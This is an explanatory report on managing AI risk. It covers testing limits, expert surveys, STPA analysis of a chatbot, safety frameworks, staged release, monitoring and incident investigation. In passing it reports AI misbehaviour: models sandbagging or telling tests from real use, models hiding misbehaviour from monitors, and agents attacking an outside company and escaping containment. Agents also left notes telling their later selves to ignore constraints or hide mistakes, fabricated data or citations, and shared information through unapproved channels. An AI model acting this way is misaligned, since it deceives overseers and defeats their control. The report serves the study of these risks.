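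The last step, that the loss would become permanent because nobody managed to stop it, is the weakest. Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team count feedback that worsens the harm but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements, strike and elect new governments, and different countries will choose different paths. A slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition fits badly with history.

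This criticism of the scenarios is fair but somewhat overstated for Kulveit's team, which discusses attempts at correction at length and argues that many would fail. It also doesn't justify complacency. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict before the most advanced systems exist, and that some of the worst disruption may come from that expectation as well as from the technology.

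The disagreement is about whether correction would keep up with the loss. Suppose people's influence over their institutions could be measured as *x*, from 0 to 1, and AI removed a fixed amount *e* each year. Suppose too that people win some influence back, but only if they have lost enough to notice and still have enough left to act:

change in a year = −*e* + 0.16 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

If *e* is 0.03, influence falls from 1 and settles at 0.75, where losses and gains balance. Jedlička's objection holds in this case, although a shock that pushed influence below 0.25 would start a decline to zero. If *e* is 0.05, losses always exceed what people can win back, and influence falls to zero. Near 0.5, the decline slows to about 0.01 a year, which could easily be mistaken for a new balance.

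Nobody knows the real values, or whether influence behaves like this at all, so the argument can't be used to estimate how likely such a catastrophe is. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking it through measures such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make. Ordinary signs of prosperity would be less useful. In a simplified projection they present, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete, so voters might see little reason to act while they still had the most power to do so.

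## Where ordinary risk management breaks down

The usual methods of risk management cannot be applied to gradual disempowerment because nobody can say how likely it is. They are also harder to apply to far more ordinary AI risks. These methods work best when an organisation knows what its product is for, what can go wrong with it and how often it has gone wrong before. Emergent and unintended effects make all three harder to know.

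*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the unsolved problems at each standard step of risk management for the most capable general-purpose models. The problems start at the first step, planning, in which the organisation sets the scope of the work.

### A product with no fixed use

To set the scope, an organisation writes down what a system is for, who will use it and where the organisation's responsibility ends. For a hospital infusion pump, this might fit on one page, stating that the pump delivers a set dose of fluid to a patient while trained staff keep watch. The later steps depend on this description because it defines what counts as a failure.

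No developer could list and test every use of a general-purpose model. Suppose a developer lists 100 uses, 20 kinds of user and 50 languages. That makes 100,000 combinations. Testing each one ten times would take a million tests, and these still wouldn't cover uses that customers invent after release. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, and existing AI risk standards mainly address systems built for one purpose.

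Responsibility is also hard to assign. A software firm may fine-tune one company's model, connect it to another company's search tool and sell the result to a hospital. There is no standard method for listing these dependencies or deciding who is responsible for each connection. As a result, some risks go unexamined at the connections, where emergent effects are likely to arise.

Regulators try to simplify risk management by sorting AI systems into risk classes. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, objects that companies respond to the classes, for example by splitting a system into parts that each stay below a threshold. A model labelled low-risk can also do serious harm as one step in a longer series of decisions. Paz does not measure how often these problems occur, so the argument shows a weakness in classification but not that classification fails in general.

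### Hazards that nobody has seen

Engineers have good methods for finding hazards in machines. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they take each part of a design, state what it should do and apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". For a cooling pipe, "less flow" leads them to ask what could block the pipe and what would then overheat. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the components, how each can fail and what each failure would cause.

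Both methods need parts with known purposes. A language model has billions of parameters, and nobody can say what any one of them should do, so an engineer learns nothing useful by asking what happens if one does "less". The methods still work on larger parts, such as a content filter or a user interface, but they can miss behaviour that emerges from the whole system.

Developers can also start from lists of known risks and databases of past incidents. The databases depend largely on voluntary reports and favour cases that attracted publicity. The lists can seem complete when they aren't, since they contain only what somebody has already seen or imagined. Before 2025, hardly anyone would have listed the risk that training a model on insecure code might lead it to suggest poisoning a husband. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) gives a simpler example, in which researchers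 got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

Developers leave some risks out by choice. The safety frameworks of leading developers mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously. Only a minority cover areas such as large-scale unlawful discrimination, although this kind of group harm is well documented. Ziosi and colleagues add that the frameworks focus more on what a model can do than on how people will deploy it.

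### Estimates without a track record

After identifying a possible accident, a nuclear engineer estimates its probability. A fault tree works backwards from the accident to the component failures that could cause it, and an event tree works forwards from an initial failure to its possible outcomes. The engineer then combines the probabilities along each path. The results are only as good as the failure rates used, which come largely from years of operating similar equipment.

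General-purpose AI has a short track record, and part of it goes out of date with each new model, so developers rely instead on tests of what a model can do. A test may show that a model can write working malicious code, but not how many criminals will use it, how many attacks will succeed or what they will cost. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to turn test results into estimates of risk.

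Test conditions also differ from real use. Testers may allow a model fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than its users will have. They usually examine one model at a time, so they would miss coordination like that among OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Bengio and colleagues call the mismatch between test results and real behaviour the "evaluation gap". They cite a medical study in which models that did well on standard tests still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

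### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent, and at higher rates it is smaller still. The developer can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is no more than about 0.1 per cent. A useful approximation is:

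upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / number of tests without a failure

If people use the system 100 million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means 100,000 failures a day. The tests cannot rule out that many failures, but they do not show that so many will happen. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure.

The US limit for aircraft failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. Confirming that by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of flying for a single aircraft. Engineers instead work out how each part can fail and how those failures combine. Bengio and colleagues point out that computer scientists cannot yet give comparable guarantees for AI, partly because they cannot reliably explain how a model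 produces its answers.

Even the limit of 0.1 per cent holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose 1 per cent of real conversations are very long and involve people in distress, the system fails in a fifth of these, and the developer tested only short conversations. The tests would find no failures, but the system would fail 200,000 times a day, twice the supposed maximum. The tests must also be independent, so 3,000 versions of the same few questions are much weaker evidence than 3,000 different ones.

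The limit is also much looser for a small group. If one user in a hundred belongs to it, only about 30 of the 3,000 tests will involve its members, and 30 tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 10 per cent.

More testing cannot solve the problem if a model behaves differently when tested, because it would only describe the model's behaviour in tests more precisely. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In experiments, models have also deliberately underperformed on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Neither finding establishes how often this distorts the results of commercial safety tests, but a developer can no longer assume that it doesn't.

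### What experts expect

When risk managers lack data on how often something has happened, they often ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries using the Delphi method. The experts gave anonymous ratings, saw the others' ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

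The survey covered 24 types of risk over the next five years. Each expert rated the severity of those within their own field by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion or comparable damage to something like democracy. These five risks had the highest average severity:

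| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, current practices | Chance with practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

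Under current practices, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note, however, that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a good track record do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The financial threshold for catastrophe is also much easier to reach than the one for deaths, so two experts who gave the same figure may have been thinking of very different disasters.

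The ranking is also less firm than it looks, because only 0.05 points separate the top five risks. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, 26.8 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so there was some agreement, but most experts left out even this risk.

The experts agreed much more about who is exposed than about the probability of catastrophe. They reached consensus in 81 per cent of cases where the typical rating was "extremely vulnerable", but in 14 per cent where it was "moderately vulnerable". Their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed sharply, which the averages conceal. An average of 21.5 per cent could come from a panel that mostly agreed, or from one in which half the members said 1 per cent and the other half said 42 per cent.

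The survey is therefore more useful to a risk manager for choosing which risks to study than for estimating how likely they are. Competition and concentration of power both ranked in the top five, and a developer could not detect either by testing its own model.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Evaluating a risk requires a limit on what is acceptable. In aviation, the regulator sets that limit. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly set their own limits and express them as capabilities a model should not have without extra safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

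Ordinary risk management breaks down when other people bear most of the harm. Suppose releasing a model a month early would earn a company $20 million but add a 1 per cent chance of an accident that costs the company $500 million and everyone else $5 billion. The company's expected loss is $5 million, so an early release looks profitable, but the expected loss to everyone, including the company, is $55 million. A more precise estimate of the probability would not change the company's incentive, whereas liability for the full loss would.

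The experts in the Delphi study saw the same mismatch. They judged users and the public most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but governments and developers of general-purpose models most responsible for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues note that this division is normal in other industries, where it usually comes with binding standards, enforcement and liability.

The choice of comparison can also make a growing risk look acceptable. Many developers assess marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what already exists. If each release is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the last, ten releases could each pass while the total risk rises to 2.6 times its original level. Ziosi and colleagues found a similar gap in developers' frameworks, which tend to judge each risk alone rather than in combination. Twenty independent risks with a 1 per cent chance each together give an 18 per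 cent chance that at least one will occur.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments could set the limits themselves, but they face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than good evidence about its risks arrives. Acting early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting may leave people unprotected.

Rules written early can become outdated. Some existing rules apply stricter requirements to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer, which a training threshold doesn't measure. Waiting is also risky. If the number of users doubles every year and a study of long-term effects takes three years, eight times as many people will be using the technology by the time the results arrive. The study may also describe a model that its developer has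 already replaced.

One of the two mistakes can be harder to correct than the other. A government can write an expiry date into a rule, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download. The case for acting on incomplete evidence is therefore stronger for irreversible releases like this than for a service that a company can withdraw in a day.

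Secrecy also contributes to the dilemma. Developers know what data they used, which safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests, and they keep much of this private. Medicines regulators face uncertainty too, but they require manufacturers to produce evidence before a drug goes on sale, although this means patients wait longer for drugs that work. Governments can obtain some of the missing evidence about AI by requiring companies to disclose what they already know.

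### Repairs that miss the interaction

When a risk is too high, safety engineers prefer to design it out. If they can't, they add guards, and they rely on warnings only as a last resort. AI developers have trouble designing risks out. According to Ziosi and colleagues, filtering the training data may keep knowledge of complex scientific subjects out of a model, but it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge after training, but users can often recover it through prompts or fine-tuning.

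Fixing one part of a system may also leave a harmful interaction in place. If a hiring model shared by many employers improved its error rate from 5 to 4 per cent, each firm would turn away fewer good applicants, but the same people could still be rejected by every firm. Harm can similarly build up across conversations. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT spread over many separate chats. Developers often test safeguards on short interactions, which would miss a pattern that develops over months.

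Bengio and colleagues describe layers of safeguards as an important tool, though they recommend no single remedy, because one layer can stop what another misses. If three filters each miss one attack in 100 and fail independently, one attack in a million gets through. But if the filters share a weakness that lets one attack in 1,000 past all three, about a thousand times as many succeed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticises the "Swiss cheese" picture of layered defences for treating the holes in the layers as random. Bengio and colleagues accept that layers may be less effective against systemic risks.

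Monitoring should catch what the earlier steps miss, but outside the EU most reporting of AI incidents is voluntary. Incident reports also capture sudden events better than slow changes in a market or in people's habits. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that only a small fraction of reported incidents leads to any visible response.

### Accidents before AI

Many of these difficulties are older than AI. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of "normal accidents". He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. The 2010 flash crash is an example of tight coupling. Perrow called these accidents normal because they are inevitable,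 though they may be rare.

Perrow also argued in *Normal Accidents* that extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of this but call Perrow's conclusion too pessimistic. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, adding backup parts, when designers can also simplify a system or loosen its connections. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Engineers can also limit the damage from an accident without foreseeing every possible cause, as they do by equipping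 ships with lifeboats.

Leveson's field, system safety, treats safety as an emergent property of a whole system, including the people and organisations that run it. The pricing and hiring examples involve emergence in the same sense, so emergence alone does not distinguish AI from other systems.

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is less novel and easier to assess than many people think. In their view, disasters that look unforeseeable usually follow warnings that organisations ignored. Boeing, for example, told regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. An AI developer makes a similar mistake when it treats good test results as proof of safety in a different setting.

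Warnings are easier to recognise after a disaster, however. Dulac and colleagues report that the Space Shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers at any time, which allowed it to fly with possible problems unresolved. Even if records show that somebody knew of a fault, managers may not have been able to pick it out from thousands of others. The cases collected by Kroll and colleagues are good evidence that organisations neglect known risks, but weaker evidence that few risks are truly unknown.

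Perrow's theory also has limits as a guide to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that anyone who applies it to a particular deployment has to show what the interactions are. A *Book Review* on an Ohio University website says that Perrow left out diffuse harm from normal operation, such as greenhouse gases from burning fuel. A gradual loss of variety in writing or science is more like that kind of harm than like a meltdown.

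### What general-purpose AI adds

The clearest difference is breadth of use. A regulator can test a medicine for a stated illness or a kettle for boiling water, even though doctors also prescribe medicines for unapproved purposes and people use electricity for almost everything. The same general-purpose model can act as a tutor, programmer and confidant, which makes its scope harder to describe, and all the later steps depend on that description.

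Opacity is less unusual, since doctors rely on trials to show that some medicines work without fully understanding how. But a machine, unlike a pill, can behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers programmed the cars to do this, whereas a language model may come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. This makes testing a less reliable substitute for understanding than it is in medicine.

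AI changes at a pace closer to that of finance than that of aviation, with leading models improving from month to month. Before the 2008 crisis, banks used new financial products that hid risk. Air traffic control, by contrast, had stayed essentially the same for 30 years when Dulac and colleagues wrote about it, so its operators could learn from long experience. The pace of AI is partly a commercial choice, since a developer could keep a model unchanged for longer, but competition makes doing so expensive.

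Other industries also face the danger of using one design in many places. After the 737 MAX crashes, regulators grounded the whole fleet for well over a year. A widely used AI model may serve hospitals, banks and schools at once, so a single fault can affect institutions that otherwise have little in common. Withdrawing a faulty model would also interrupt every service built on it, and no single regulator oversees them all.

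AI therefore differs from other technologies mostly in degree. Its most distinctive problem is that a general-purpose model can undermine both the description of its use and the tests of its behaviour. The review by Ziosi and colleagues gives a similarly mixed picture. They classify just under half of their 39 open problems as conflicts with, or challenges to, established risk management, about a third as failures to apply methods that experts already agree on, and most of the rest as reflecting a lack of scientific consensus.

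Many narrower systems mostly need ordinary risk management, done properly. The developers of the health-cost algorithm could have compared its scores with patients' actual health, and the hiring vendor could have checked for adverse impact by position. The case for special treatment is much stronger for general-purpose models and for markets in which many systems interact, because even a diligent organisation cannot list all the important hazards beforehand.

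## Methods for risks that cannot be listed in advance

An organisation that cannot list every hazard can still study how its system is controlled, search for failures without working from a list, release it to a few people first, and investigate what goes wrong afterwards.

### Analysing control instead of components

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that arise when the parts of a system interact. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate the need for it with accidents in which no part failed. The Mars Polar Lander was meant to switch off its descent engines on touchdown, which it detected with sensors in its legs. Unfolding the legs in flight also triggered the sensors, as engineers would have expected. But nobody had put this into the software's requirements, so the software switched the engines off 40 metres above the surface.

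STPA treats such an accident as a failure of control. A controller, which can be a program, a person or an organisation, uses feedback to form a picture of the situation and acts on that picture. In the version of the lander example in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), the unsafe action was switching off the engines in the air, which the controller did because misleading feedback had given it a false picture.

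The analysis has four steps, which *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies to products that contain machine learning:

1. The analyst lists losses, meaning things people value and could lose, and hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to a loss.
2. The analyst draws the control structure, which shows who controls what, by which actions and with what feedback.
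3. For each control action, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to omit it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. The analyst looks for the causes of each unsafe action and writes constraints that would prevent them.

### STPA applied to a chatbot

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot in which many users confide. An analyst might begin with three losses, one at each level of harm:

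| Loss | Hazard that could lead to it |
|---|---|
| A user dies or suffers serious harm to their health | The chatbot encourages a dangerous belief or plan in a person in crisis |
| Some groups of users regularly get worse help | Answers contain more errors when the user is upset or writes in a dialect |
| The public loses a reliable source of knowledge | The chatbot repeats one false claim in millions of conversations |

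The control structure has several layers. The safety monitor is a second program that reads conversations and can switch the chatbot to a crisis mode, in which the chatbot stops discussing the user's plan and directs them to human help.

| Controller | Controls | Main actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The company | Sets rules, orders changes | Company reports, inspections |
| Release manager | Versions of the chatbot | Releases, delays or withdraws an update | Test results, user ratings |
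| Safety monitor | Single conversations | Switches to crisis mode, alerts staff | The text of the conversation |
| Chatbot | Its exchange with the user | Answers, refuses, suggests help | The user's replies |

The switch to crisis mode can be unsafe in at least four ways. The monitor may never switch, because the user reveals a plan bit by bit over several chats. It may switch wrongly and cut short a conversation with someone who has nobody else to talk to. It may switch only after the chatbot has endorsed the plan, or switch back after a single calm message.

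The analyst then looks for causes. The monitor may have missed the plan because it reads each chat separately. The company may have made it less sensitive after users complained about false alarms. Or the monitor may have sent the command after a software update had broken its connection to the chatbot. Each cause suggests a constraint, such as requiring the monitor to take account of warning signs in a user's earlier chats. This constraint affects privacy, so the analyst should add loss of privacy to the list of losses and repeat the analysis.

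The release manager's actions need the same analysis. Releasing an update to everyone is unsafe if the update makes the chatbot more likely to encourage people in crisis. Flattery raises ratings, so a manager who takes higher ratings to mean that users are better off might release it anyway. OpenAI made this mistake with its GPT-4o update in April 2025, even though the rating system counted correctly and the training worked as designed. An analyst could have found the weakness without thinking of sycophancy, by asking whether the manager's feedback would look different if the update were harming people.

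That is easy to write with hindsight, and the evidence that analysts would find such faults beforehand is mixed. Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus many others, at a lower cost. However, they helped to develop the method, and their examples come mostly from aircraft, spacecraft and vehicles. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to three AI systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an insulin-dosing program and image generators used by artists. They found that the steps could be applied with some adaptation, for example to deal with opaque models and contested ideas of harm. They did not test whether the analysis reduced accidents.

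As *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) notes, STPA does not focus on likelihood, so an analyst may finish with hundreds of unsafe actions and no figures for ranking them. It can miss a hazard if nobody lists the loss that hazard could cause. The analysis also stops at the system's boundary. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a builder who can put a safety fence on the roof under repair but not on the neighbour's. A single employer's analysis would therefore leave out the nine other employers that use the same hiring model. A regulator could draw the boundary around the whole market if it had the power to act there.

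Researchers have begun to use the method on the most capable models. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) stresses that each AI system may operate exactly as trained and still contribute to a hazard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) turns the hazard of outdated safeguards into a constraint that the operator must detect when a model's abilities exceed what its safeguards can handle, then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

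### Searching without a list

In open-ended red teaming, a developer asks testers to explore a model freely and report anything worrying. A developer can also search records of real use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches past ChatGPT conversations where users' settings allow it. The company uses AI models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse, judge whether ChatGPT did something to cause it, and sort the failures into themes.

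Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, a user had just felt a strong earthquake, and ChatGPT insisted there was no evidence of one. In another, ChatGPT misread an ambiguous request and wrote spreadsheet code that deleted the user's data. The judges also detected known differences between GPT-4o and its successors, such as GPT-5's cooler tone, without being told what to look for. More capable models were better judges.

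This is good evidence that a developer can find individual harm that it never thought to test for. But a search that starts from unhappy users will tend to miss sycophancy, because people enjoy it. It also misses harm to people who never use the system, such as applicants whom an employer's model rejects. Sheahan doesn't estimate what share of failures the judges find, so a month in which they find few could mean that the model is behaving well or that users like the ways it fails.

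Custom tests only partly address risks that cannot be listed in advance. They can match a particular use better than a general benchmark, but the organisation still has to decide what to measure. In August 2026, NIST published a draft method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

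A capability threshold commits a developer in advance not to release a model that can do a certain dangerous thing, or continue training it, until specified safeguards are in place. A complete threshold includes a measure of the danger and a measure of how well the safeguards work. Suppose a developer judges that a model without safeguards would enable ten serious attacks a year, and it will accept one attack in ten years. The safeguards must then stop 99 per cent of the attacks. If the developer can show only that they stop 90 per cent, it has to delay release or further training.

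The threshold also needs a margin, because a model's ability can rise between tests. In the earlier example of a 20-step attack, a small gain in accuracy per step could triple the success rate. A developer should therefore start preparing its safeguards well before a model reaches the threshold.

Thresholds can deal with an ability that appears suddenly, as long as somebody has named the ability and tests for it often enough. They suit dangers that a single model could create, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. They are of little use against group harm, which depends on how an organisation uses a model, or against harm from millions of people using an ordinary model.

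### What twelve developers have promised

Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

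One criterion was a commitment to look for previously unknown kinds of risk before release. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero. The other three, Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA, scored no more than 10 per cent, for brief remarks such as NVIDIA's statement that it may test for "emerging risks". OpenAI once made such a commitment in an early version of its framework, which promised a dedicated team effort to find and add new categories of risk. Companies scored slightly better on commitments to look for new risks after release. Meta and Cohere scored 50 per cent, but nine companies scored 10 per cent or less.

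All 12 also scored below 25 per cent for defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. Many use words such as "severe" without defining them. Several judge their own risk relative to their competitors', so if one company lowers its standards, others may follow.

The scores describe documents and may not reflect what the companies do. For example, OpenAI's framework did not promise Sheahan's search for unknown failures, which was published a month later. Conversely, xAI released a model without publishing the test results that its framework had led people to expect. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped G42 write its framework, and they describe their benchmark as an aspiration. But the finding of a zero score is firmer than the ranking of companies, because it takes little judgement to see that a promise is missing from a document.

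Some of the frameworks have since changed. The assessment covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic released a third version, which dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if necessary, and explained its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues mention this version but did not score it. They also found that xAI and Google DeepMind had revised their frameworks to replace some firm commitments with weaker wording, without a clear explanation. xAI, for example, no longer committed to having outsiders test its safeguards.

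### Release in stages

A developer that cannot predict how a system will fail can limit how many people are exposed when it does. In a staged release, the developer gives the system first to its own staff, then to a small share of users, and expands access only if nothing serious goes wrong.

Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and a new version fails badly in one conversation in 100,000. A full release would cause 7,000 failures in a week, while a week-long trial with 1 per cent of users would cause about 70. If people report one failure in 20, the company has a 97 per cent chance of hearing about at least one of the 70. But a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably go unreported during the trial, then occur ten times a day after a full release.

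OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides some evidence that staged release works. The company gave a small number of its staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The staff saw new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI then paused access and used what it had learned to write new tests. This is a single case, described by the company involved.

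Internal use has its own dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked an outside company during an internal evaluation. METR had warned in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its public release. A stage can also be too short or measure the wrong thing. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment to warm chatbots built up over a month, so a one-week trial would have missed most of it. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update relied too much on users' ratings.

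### Monitoring after release

Monitoring programs check a model's inputs and outputs while it is in use. Some check each action before it takes effect, which can prevent harm but slows the system down. Others review records afterwards, which is cheaper but can only limit further damage. Staff then examine the cases that the programs flag.

METR, an outside organisation, lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which its staff tried to get past the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities at both companies, so a company that had relied on either system would have been less protected than it thought.

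Monitoring can also become less effective over time. Großmann cites experiments in which training against a monitor encouraged a model to conceal misbehaviour, and others in which monitoring became less reliable when agents had information about it. METR wrote in October 2026 that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems. Companies therefore have to keep testing the monitor as well as the model. Stelling and colleagues gave six of the 12 developers they assessed scores of 10 per cent or less on commitments to check whether their safeguards still work.

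A company's monitoring mainly catches harm to individuals. It shows harm to groups only if the company can break its results down by group, and it misses harm that builds up across several companies' products.

### Incident reports and who writes them

In aviation, pilots and airlines report near misses as well as crashes, and investigators look for recurring causes. AI developers have only recently begun to report systematically on their own systems, and events in September 2026 tested how well this reporting works.

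On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a little-used German wiki. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI published the framework on 17 September and disclosed six more incidents, which Forlini describes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). In two, models left notes instructing their later selves to ignore their constraints or hide mistakes. In two others, models made up data or a citation. In the last two, agents shared information through channels that nobody had approved for that purpose.

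These disclosures let other developers check for the same behaviour before it causes harm. But voluntary reporting has limits, because OpenAI decides which incidents to publish, and it promised a framework only after outsiders had exposed an incident it had not disclosed. The reports are also hard to turn into estimates of risk. OpenAI said that one kind of note appeared 27 times and another "many" times. Since 27 cases in a thousand attempts would be alarming and 27 in a billion might not be, a report needs to give the number of attempts as well as incidents.

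A report of what happened also does not show why it happened. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone does not show that a model has harmful aims, because researchers who investigated worrying behaviour have mostly found harmless explanations. The remedy depends on the cause. If a model cheated because an instruction was unclear, the developer can rewrite the instruction. If training rewarded cheating, the developer has to change the training, and other models trained the same way may have the same fault.

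### Investigations of root causes

On 28 July 2026, METR proposed that outside researchers lead or closely review investigations of serious incidents. It had already documented 44 cases at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedy would address the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

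The investigation of the July incident fell well short of this. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, looking mostly at one week in July. Their scope excluded earlier incidents in training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned remedies, according to their report as reposted by beSpacific (2026). They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made inaccessible even to its own researchers. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objects that the report was not independent, because OpenAI could remove material from it. The investigators partly answer this objection by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cases they note.

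The public learned far more about the agents' reasoning from even this limited inquiry than it would have from a company's summary. But the inquiry could not trace the behaviour back to the training or judge whether the remedy would work, both of which METR had asked of a root-cause investigation. In Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says people would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. The article calls for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence.

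In a letter published by Capitol Releases (2026), US politicians asked OpenAI to list all incidents in which its agents had escaped containment and to say whether it had restricted the outside investigators' access. Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 more questions ahead of a planned Senate inquiry, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Such letters can bring out facts about a single case, but they do not replace a regular process that covers every developer and every serious incident.

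No reporting system helps a job applicant who never learns why ten employers turned her down, or a reader whose books have become slightly more alike.

### Measuring a whole market or population

To find harm of that sort, researchers have to measure outcomes across all employers in a region or all sellers in a market, because records from one company do not show whether risks are accumulating or affecting many people in the same way. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) notes that either process can turn risks to individuals or groups into large-scale risks.

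The best evidence for the method is the study of German petrol stations, which detected the effect of pricing software by comparing whole local markets. An equivalent study of hiring would link applications across employers and count the people whom every employer rejects.

Such studies need many markets or communities. Adding more people to each one helps much less, because outcomes within the same market or community are correlated. Models with correlated errors add little to one another for the same reason. With 20 towns of 1,000 people each and a correlation of only 0.02 between the outcomes of people in the same town, the 20,000 people provide about as much information as 950 people chosen independently.

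The way companies release products makes this harder. When an update reaches every user within two days, no place is left without it for comparison. Releasing it in stages to randomly chosen individuals does not help with harm that non-users share. A company could instead release a product region by region, at randomly chosen times, so that researchers could compare regions that have it with regions still waiting. Some people would then have to wait for something useful, and the method would only detect effects that appear before the last region gets the product. A decline in the variety of scientific research could take ten years, which is longer than any company will wait.

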